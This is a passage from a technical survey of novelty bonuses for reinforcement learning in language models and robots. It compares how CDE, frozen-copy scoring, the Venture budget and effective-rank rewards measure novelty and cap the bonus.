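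They also tried other measures of novelty in place of the embeddings. Pass@16 was 73.2% with the sentence encoder, 68.2% when they counted new four-word sequences, and 67.9% when they rewarded answers to which the policy assigned low probability. Their explanation is that answers can use new wording for the same line of reasoning, and embeddings are better at detecting this.

If only correct answers can earn a bonus, the model gets no bonus on problems where every answer is wrong, and the task reward gives no guidance there either. Progress on these problems has to come from what the model learns elsewhere, or from a separate mechanism such as ExTra's restarts.

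### Capping the bonus

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a visit count, converting sentence embeddings into short codes and counting how often each code appeared. Most answers received the same code or neighbouring ones, so the team concluded that embeddings distinguish poorly between lines of reasoning. ExTra's results suggest otherwise, although the methods differ in more than the encoder. Converting a vector into a short code may also discard small differences that cosine similarity preserves.

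CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, instead rewards answers that the current policy finds improbable. Its measure B is the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability the policy gives each token. The total reward is:

r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

Here r is the task reward, ω and α are weights, and κ sets the cap. If r is −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1, the bonus can raise the total to at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues introduced the cap because an unlimited bonus might encourage improbable but poor answers. If a task gives wrong answers a reward of 0, their cap is also 0, so only correct answers can earn a bonus.

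A cap would also stop an embedding distance from overwhelming the task reward, but once every correct answer reaches the cap, they all get the same bonus and novelty no longer affects which one training reinforces most.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6% when its weight was high at first and it was later removed abruptly. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%.

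Another version of CDE comes closer to using hidden states. It trains up to 16 value heads on a shared language model and rewards text on which their predictions disagree. Dai and colleagues prove that in an idealised linear environment, this disagreement estimates the square root of an elliptical bonus. The value loss keeps changing the shared layers, so the embeddings are not fixed. In their run, however, the average disagreement fell steadily, as expected if the heads were learning from more data. This is evidence against lasting inflation of the bonus in that run, though the fall could have masked some growth in the hidden states.

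### Scoring novelty with a frozen copy

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, measure novelty using the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the model before reinforcement learning, rather than its hidden states. For each answer, they average −log p over the 100 tokens that the frozen model finds least likely. They then standardise this score among the correct answers to the same problem, limit it to between −2 and 2, and multiply it by 0.1. Wrong answers get no novelty bonus.

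They froze the model because, they argue, a measure based on the current policy would drift towards whatever the policy already does well, which would weaken the incentive for diversity. They did not run the same bonus with the current policy's probabilities, so they did not measure whether freezing helps.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on logic puzzles and tested on mathematics. On the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 was 29.0% without the bonus and 36.0% with it, while pass@1 rose from 2.8% to 3.2%. With the bonus, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but the model's success rate on a single attempt improved only slightly.

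The bonus also changed how the model reasoned in its written solutions to these problems. Ordinary training had reduced the average number of passages that tried out a hypothesis from 2.0 to 0.6, and the average number that abandoned an approach from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the number of passages trying out a hypothesis recovered to about 60% of its earlier level, and the number abandoning an approach recovered fully. Maniparambil and colleagues obtained these figures with a separate classifier, so they don't depend on the score that the training rewarded.

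The hidden states could also come from a frozen copy of the model. For RepExp, this would mean running each answer through the starting model and computing C from its hidden states. As with any frozen encoder, this would stop drift, though the policy could still exploit the encoder's quirks. It would also require an extra pass through the model and, in most setups, memory for a second copy. Where training changes only a small set of added weights, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, switching those weights off recovers the original model without a second copy.

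### Setting a budget for novelty

A bonus that also rewards failed attempts needs some other limit. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) proposes a budget for robots controlled by GR00T N1.7. This model's vision-language part interprets camera images and a written instruction, and a separate action head produces the robot's movements. Reinforcement learning updates the action head and a value head but leaves the vision-language part unchanged.

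Venture computes an RND bonus from the output of the unchanged part, combined with the robot's state. The same observation therefore always gives the same embedding. Training changes only the RND predictor and the running statistics that standardise its error. Yardımcı gives the bonus before any success because the method is meant for tasks the robot has never solved, where a bonus that required correctness would give no reward.

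He set the weight so that the novelty rewards in an average episode add up to one tenth of the reward for one success. To check whether the total would stay at that level, he replayed 900 stored episodes in 205 rounds, updating the predictor and statistics after each round. The average novelty reward per episode started at the target of 0.10, dropped to 0.04 or 0.05 for four rounds, and then settled at 0.08 to 0.09.

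The size of the bonus depended heavily on the initial values of the normalisation statistics. The test above took these values from data. When Yardımcı instead started with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the novelty rewards were 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success from the fifth round on. The behaviour in the stored episodes was the same in both tests, so the different starting values had raised the bonus to more than twenty times its budget.

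The choice of layer also mattered. Yardımcı trained the predictor on tasks the robot could solve and measured how often it scored an episode of an unsolved task as more novel than one of a solved task. Within a pool of 90 tasks, it did so 81% to 89% of the time using the output of the vision-language part, but only 44% to 46% of the time using a late input to the action head, where chance would give 50%.

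The first training runs, with one seed each, showed no gain on tasks where the robot had started with no successes. On ten tasks left out of training, the robot succeeded in 75 of 100 episodes with the bonus and 66 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The fixed encoder and the budget addressed the size of the bonus, but there is no evidence yet that the bonus helps the robot solve new tasks.

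The following table compares where the methods get their measure of novelty and how they limit it.

| Work | Source of the novelty measure | What earns the bonus | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues | Hidden states of the current policy | All answers, unless the whole group is wrong | 0.01 per answer |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Hidden states of the current policy | All stories | Standardised, with a weight of 0.1 |
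| Punjwani and Goldblum | Hidden states of the current explorer | Correct answers | No fixed limit with RND |
| Hu and colleagues | Separate sentence encoder | Correct answers | About 1 per answer |
| Dai and colleagues | Probabilities of the current policy, or the value heads | All answers | A fraction of the task reward or advantage |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Probabilities of a frozen copy | Correct answers | 0.2 per answer |
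| Yardımcı | Output of the part of the model that gets no updates | All states more novel than the recent average | About a tenth of one success per episode, on average |

### Effective rank and resets

Other work rewards the effective rank of a model's hidden states, which measures how many directions they spread over. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of a matrix of hidden states, and pᵢ is σᵢ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

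exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This measure equals 1 if all the hidden states lie along one direction and 2 if they spread equally over two. Doubling every hidden state leaves it unchanged, so scaling them all up by the same factor does not increase it.

Training can raise the effective rank of a model's hidden states by stretching some directions more than others, even if the model writes exactly the same text. For example, hidden states with singular values of 1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 1.36. If training stretches only the weaker direction tenfold, the effective rank rises to 2. A designer who rewards effective rank therefore has to check the hidden states of a fixed set of answers for this change, or compute the rank with a frozen copy of the model.

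A bonus can also disappear too soon, as GLANCE's did early in training, which made resets necessary. Punjwani and Goldblum likewise start every explorer with new RND networks. If a reset erases the record of earlier answers, those answers earn a bonus again even though the model has written nothing new. A test that re-scores old answers to detect drift in the hidden states should therefore compare two checkpoints with no reset between them, because a reset also changes the scores.
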